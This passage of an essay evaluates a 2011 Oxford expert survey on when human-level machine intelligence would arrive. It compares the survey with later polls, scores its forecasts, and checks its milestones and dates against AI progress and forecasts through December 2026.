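The same problem affects the survey whose definition is perhaps closest to the 2011 one. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous round gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes these participants as junior AI professionals who expect such AI by 2040 and fear terrible consequences, though it calls this description an oversimplification. Their median is 20 years earlier than the Oxford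 audience's 2050, which could reflect 14 years of progress in AI or a different kind of participant.

### When they answered

Isolating the effect of a survey's date requires asking similar respondents the same question at different times. The AI Impacts surveys come closest to this. Their 50% year for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. The 2023 survey covered four more publication venues, but researchers from the new venues held similar views to those from the original two, so the larger sample probably did not cause the change. The obvious explanation is the progress in AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, including the launch of ChatGPT.

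Muehlhauser had noticed a different pattern. Judging by eye from a chart of older forecasts, he thought the median predicted date had moved back by about one year per calendar year, so that human-level machine intelligence always seemed 10 to 50 years away. He suggested that people with no real idea when a technology will arrive may choose a date in that range because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident. The 2011 median, 39 years away, fits this explanation. The 2023 result is also within the range, but the predicted date had moved 13 years earlier in a single year instead of moving later.

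The 2011 and 2023 surveys are also similar enough to conclude, cautiously, that the expected arrival of human-level machine intelligence very probably moved closer. Among respondents who had to name years for given probabilities, the 50% year was 39 years away in 2011 and 17 years away in 2023. The 2023 survey used a stricter definition, and its respondents were published AI researchers rather than people who had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence. Both differences should have made the 2023 answers later, but they were earlier. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the surveys' methods of averaging differ and the 2023 condition rules out more kinds of delay.

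The two 2026 polls in the table cannot show how far this shift has continued. They took place within about three months of each other, yet their results differ by 17 years, or by more without LEAP's condition. Timing can hardly explain that gap, but the differences in who answered and what they had to forecast are large enough to explain it. The matching 2050 results from 2011 and 2026 are therefore not evidence that expert opinion did not change.

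### Ratings of the consequences

Müller and Bostrom reused the five grades of outcome from the 2011 form, with a small change to the last. "Extremely bad/existential catastrophe" became "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", which makes it clearer that the two phrases mean the same thing. On average, their respondents gave these probabilities:

- 24% to an extremely good outcome;
- 28% to one that was good on balance;
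- 17% to a more or less neutral one;
- 13% to one that was bad on balance;
- 18% to an extremely bad one.

This distribution is less concentrated at the extremes than the 2011 answers. The AGI participants came closest to the 2011 pattern, giving 28% to the best outcome and 24% to the worst, or 52% in total. The most cited authors gave these two outcomes a total of 28% and gave 40% to "on balance good".

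The most cited authors agreed with the 2011 respondents about the 50% year but apparently not about the probability of an extremely bad outcome. They put that probability at 8%, compared with 6% for the Greek association and 18% for the Thessaloniki group. Estimates of this risk seem to have varied more between groups than estimates of the 50% year did. The 18% average for all four groups is a poor summary because it depends heavily on how many people from each group replied.

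Like the 2011 respondents, many people in a much larger 2023 survey gave weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

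## How the forecasts have held up

Events soon settled the last question on the form. In February 2011, a month after the conference, Watson beat two human champions at *Jeopardy*. The respondents' median probability for this was 64.5%, and their answers ranged from 30% to 90%. (One person thought Watson had already won, having mistaken a training match for the real one.)

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median answer, 64.5%, scores (1 − 0.645)² = 0.126. The average score was worse, at least 0.157, because the mean answer was only 60.3% and any spread around the mean increases the average squared difference.

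The good score of 0.126 reflects a lot of luck. If Watson had lost, the same answer would have scored 0.416. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave many events a 64.5% chance, and saw 64.5% of them happen, would average 0.229, barely better than always saying 50%. Having 35 respondents makes little difference, since they were all forecasting the same match. Forecasting a match four weeks away between known contestants is also very different from forecasting a technology that may be decades away.

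### Who would build it, and what it would be like

Respondents gave industry, academia and the military the highest probabilities of being first to develop human-level machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant differences among the three. Respondents generally gave lower probabilities to small groups, open source projects and "other" developers.

Companies have since pulled far ahead. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable AI models to industry, and the leading models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, enough to buy far more computing power than a university can afford.

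It is still unclear who will build human-level machine intelligence first. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a state might quickly take over a strategically important breakthrough, and that could still happen. But an equal split between industry and academia would be hard to defend now. Their broader conclusion, that a large organisation was more likely to succeed than a small project, has held up better, although small projects can become large ones, as DeepMind did after Google bought it in 2014.

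Thirty-two people answered the question about how the first human-level machine intelligence would be designed. Eight expected it to be extremely close to biology, meaning a whole brain emulation. Twelve expected it to be substantially inspired by biology, and the other twelve expected it to be completely artificial. If the three options were equally popular, chance would produce differences at least this large about 60% of the time, so the group had no clear favourite.

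The progress of artificial neural networks makes the first option look the least likely. The units in these networks are loosely modelled on nerve cells, but developers set the connections between them with a mathematical procedure that uses enormous amounts of text and other data, rather than copying them from a brain. Whether this counts as "substantially inspired by biology" or "completely artificial" depends on how much weight one gives to the original idea of imitating nerve cells. The form compared the completely artificial option to how planes relate to birds, but this doesn't help much in choosing between the two, because planes also share a feature with birds, their wings.

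Brain emulation has moved much more slowly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 70 million in a mouse's brain. A wiring diagram is only a first step, since an emulation also has to reproduce how each cell responds to its inputs. An emulation could probably come first only if progress on neural networks stalled for a long time.

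### The milestones

In the fourth question, Sandberg and Bostrom asked for a milestone that would make the respondent expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Their report lists 24 answers, including two from people who could not name a milestone. Some are too vague to check, such as "abstract skills transfer, systems bootstrap". The table shows the clearest answers.

| Milestone | Position in December 2026 | End of the five years |
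|---|---|---|
| AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones | Reached in September 2026 | September 2031 |
| The Turing test | Disputed; March 2025 if it counts | March 2030 |
| The Turing test, plus logical processes and creative or critical thinking | Disputed; September 2026 if it counts | September 2031 |
| Winning an Oxford Union-style debate | Disputed; June 2026 if it counts | June 2031 |
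| A human-level AI researcher | Disputed; November 2026 if it counts | November 2031 |
| Emulation of a mammal's brain | Not reached | – |

The respondent who mentioned mathematicians listed four events, any one of which would be enough. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. By October, according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of other open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI is now at least the equal of the best mathematicians at proving theorems, which is the most natural reading of the milestone. A stricter reading could also require deciding which questions are worth asking, as the best mathematicians do.

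In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then say which was the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona, but only 36% of the time when it wasn't. Expert judges with several hours would be harder to fool. One survey respondent would have accepted the Turing test alone or, failing that, an emulated primate brain. Another also wanted logical and creative or critical thinking, which the mathematical results arguably demonstrate.

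*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This is strong evidence that AI has the ability the debate milestone was presumably meant to measure. But winning an Oxford Union debate is a different task from persuading study participants, because the debate has a live audience that can interrupt the speakers and votes at the end.

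The evidence on AI researchers comes mainly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

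AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do the whole job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. But the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The milestone therefore seems close, and someone who thinks a human-level researcher need not be particularly good might say that AI has reached it.

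Eight of the 24 answers mention emulating or uploading a brain, but nobody has emulated a mammal's brain. One respondent specified a monkey "without legal regulation in place", another a monkey emulation that performed like a monkey, and a third a mammal with "carefully observed, realistic behavior". Other answers mentioned rats, apes, toddlers and a child of seven or eight. These respondents seem to have expected machines to pass through animal and childhood stages on the way to adult intelligence. Instead, AI was solving famous mathematical problems while still making mistakes when counting coffee mugs in a picture.

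One answer has proved wrong. A respondent wrote that the milestone had "already passed", which implied human-level machine intelligence by January 2016. The earliest deadline among the other answers in the table is March 2030.

### The dates so far

The survey's median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050. Straight lines from zero in January 2011 through these two points imply a chance of about 9% by the end of 2026 and about 14% by the end of 2030. These figures are rough, especially since the two medians may come from different respondents. The question assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and none has, so the figures need no correction for that condition.

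The poll implied a 91% chance that human-level machine intelligence would not arrive by the end of 2026. If it has not arrived by then, the poll's Brier score for that forecast would be about 0.008. That is close to a perfect 0, but a forecast of "never" would score exactly 0, so comparing the poll with rival forecasts is a better test. Non-arrival would favour the "never" forecast over the poll by only 1.1 to 1. It would favour the poll by less than 2 to 1 over a forecast that gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2026.

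Some serious forecasters were close to that second position. At the end of 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AGI peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. A few more years without such a machine would count against his forecast much more than against those of the Oxford respondents.

Arrival by the end of 2030 would be more informative. The poll's 14% would then score about 0.75, and the result would favour a forecast of 50% over the poll's by almost 4 to 1. That would be good evidence that people who expected faster progress had understood something that most people at the conference had missed. The respondents could still have been reasonable, because events with a 14% chance happen about one time in seven.

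A later arrival than forecast could be harder to interpret, because the question excluded catastrophes but not a deliberate pause. If governments or companies agreed to stop development for 20 years, the respondents' dates could prove too early even if they had judged the technology correctly.

### Do today's models meet the 2011 definition?

All of this assumes that human-level machine intelligence has not already arrived. The three abilities in the 2011 definition (scientific creativity, common sense and social skills) are a good place to start checking this assumption.

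The mathematical results are strong evidence of scientific creativity, at least where a computer can check the answer. Developers improve models by rewarding correct solutions, which is harder when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's tests suggest that this difficulty matters, since models struggled to design evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

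Models are less consistent on common-sense questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in an early trial. On text-only questions, models may have caught up with people. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants, and its makers have crossed out their statement that this score beats every model.

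The evidence on social skills is narrower. Persuading a stranger and passing for human in a short chat are impressive, but they do not show that a model could manage a team for a year or help a family through a crisis.

An AI that substitutes for a worker also has to complete long tasks. METR measures this ability with a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

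The exact length of the time horizons is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doublings also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

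A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are largely about software and tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in actual use at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Even if these ratios are several times too high, a long horizon on METR's tasks would not show that a model can replace an employee for that long.

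Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that AI had already reached general intelligence. They compared the leading models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations. Their argument has become stronger as models have improved, but it is mainly about generality, the ability to attempt almost any kind of task. The 2011 definition also requires the machine to do nearly all such tasks well enough to replace a person. The public models of December 2026 probably fall short of that because they are weak at vision, open-ended judgement and long, messy projects. Unreleased models may be closer.

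### Current forecasts and their record

Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. The most striking error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In his review, the leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too fast. What they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

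Forecasters did better on questions about the near future. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They overestimated the result on one software test (88% against an actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%). Their largest error was on the combined revenue of three AI companies, which they forecast at $16 billion but was actually $30.4 billion. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so we can't use accuracy on one-year questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust.

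Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

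The shortest current forecasts put human-level machine intelligence earlier than almost anyone at the Oxford conference expected. In November 2026 Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. He has used the term to mean a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, a lower bar than the 2011 definition.

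The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work and outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If this forecast is right, human-level machine intelligence has a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028, the year by which the median respondent in 2011 gave it a 10% chance.

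This forecast changed quickly. In August the group reported that its dates had barely moved, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's AI researchers before 2029. All the members now expect this in 2027. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance in the group's most aggressive model. The group was reasonable to revise its forecast after such a surprise, but its model is an unreliable guide to the next year because it so recently failed to predict the present.

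Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR's evidence is about AI that automates AI research, which people who expect slower progress often accept will happen soon. They doubt that this automation would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, since other fields may require data that is slow to collect. This is probably the most important disagreement for the 2011 dates, because the survey's definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects the full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, partly because experiments need scarce computing power.

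Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that slower adaptation by people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The chasm is a reason to expect human-level machine intelligence later, but slow adaptation is not, because the 2011 definition requires only that a machine *can* substitute for people. A machine could meet that definition years before most employers had reorganised their work to use it.
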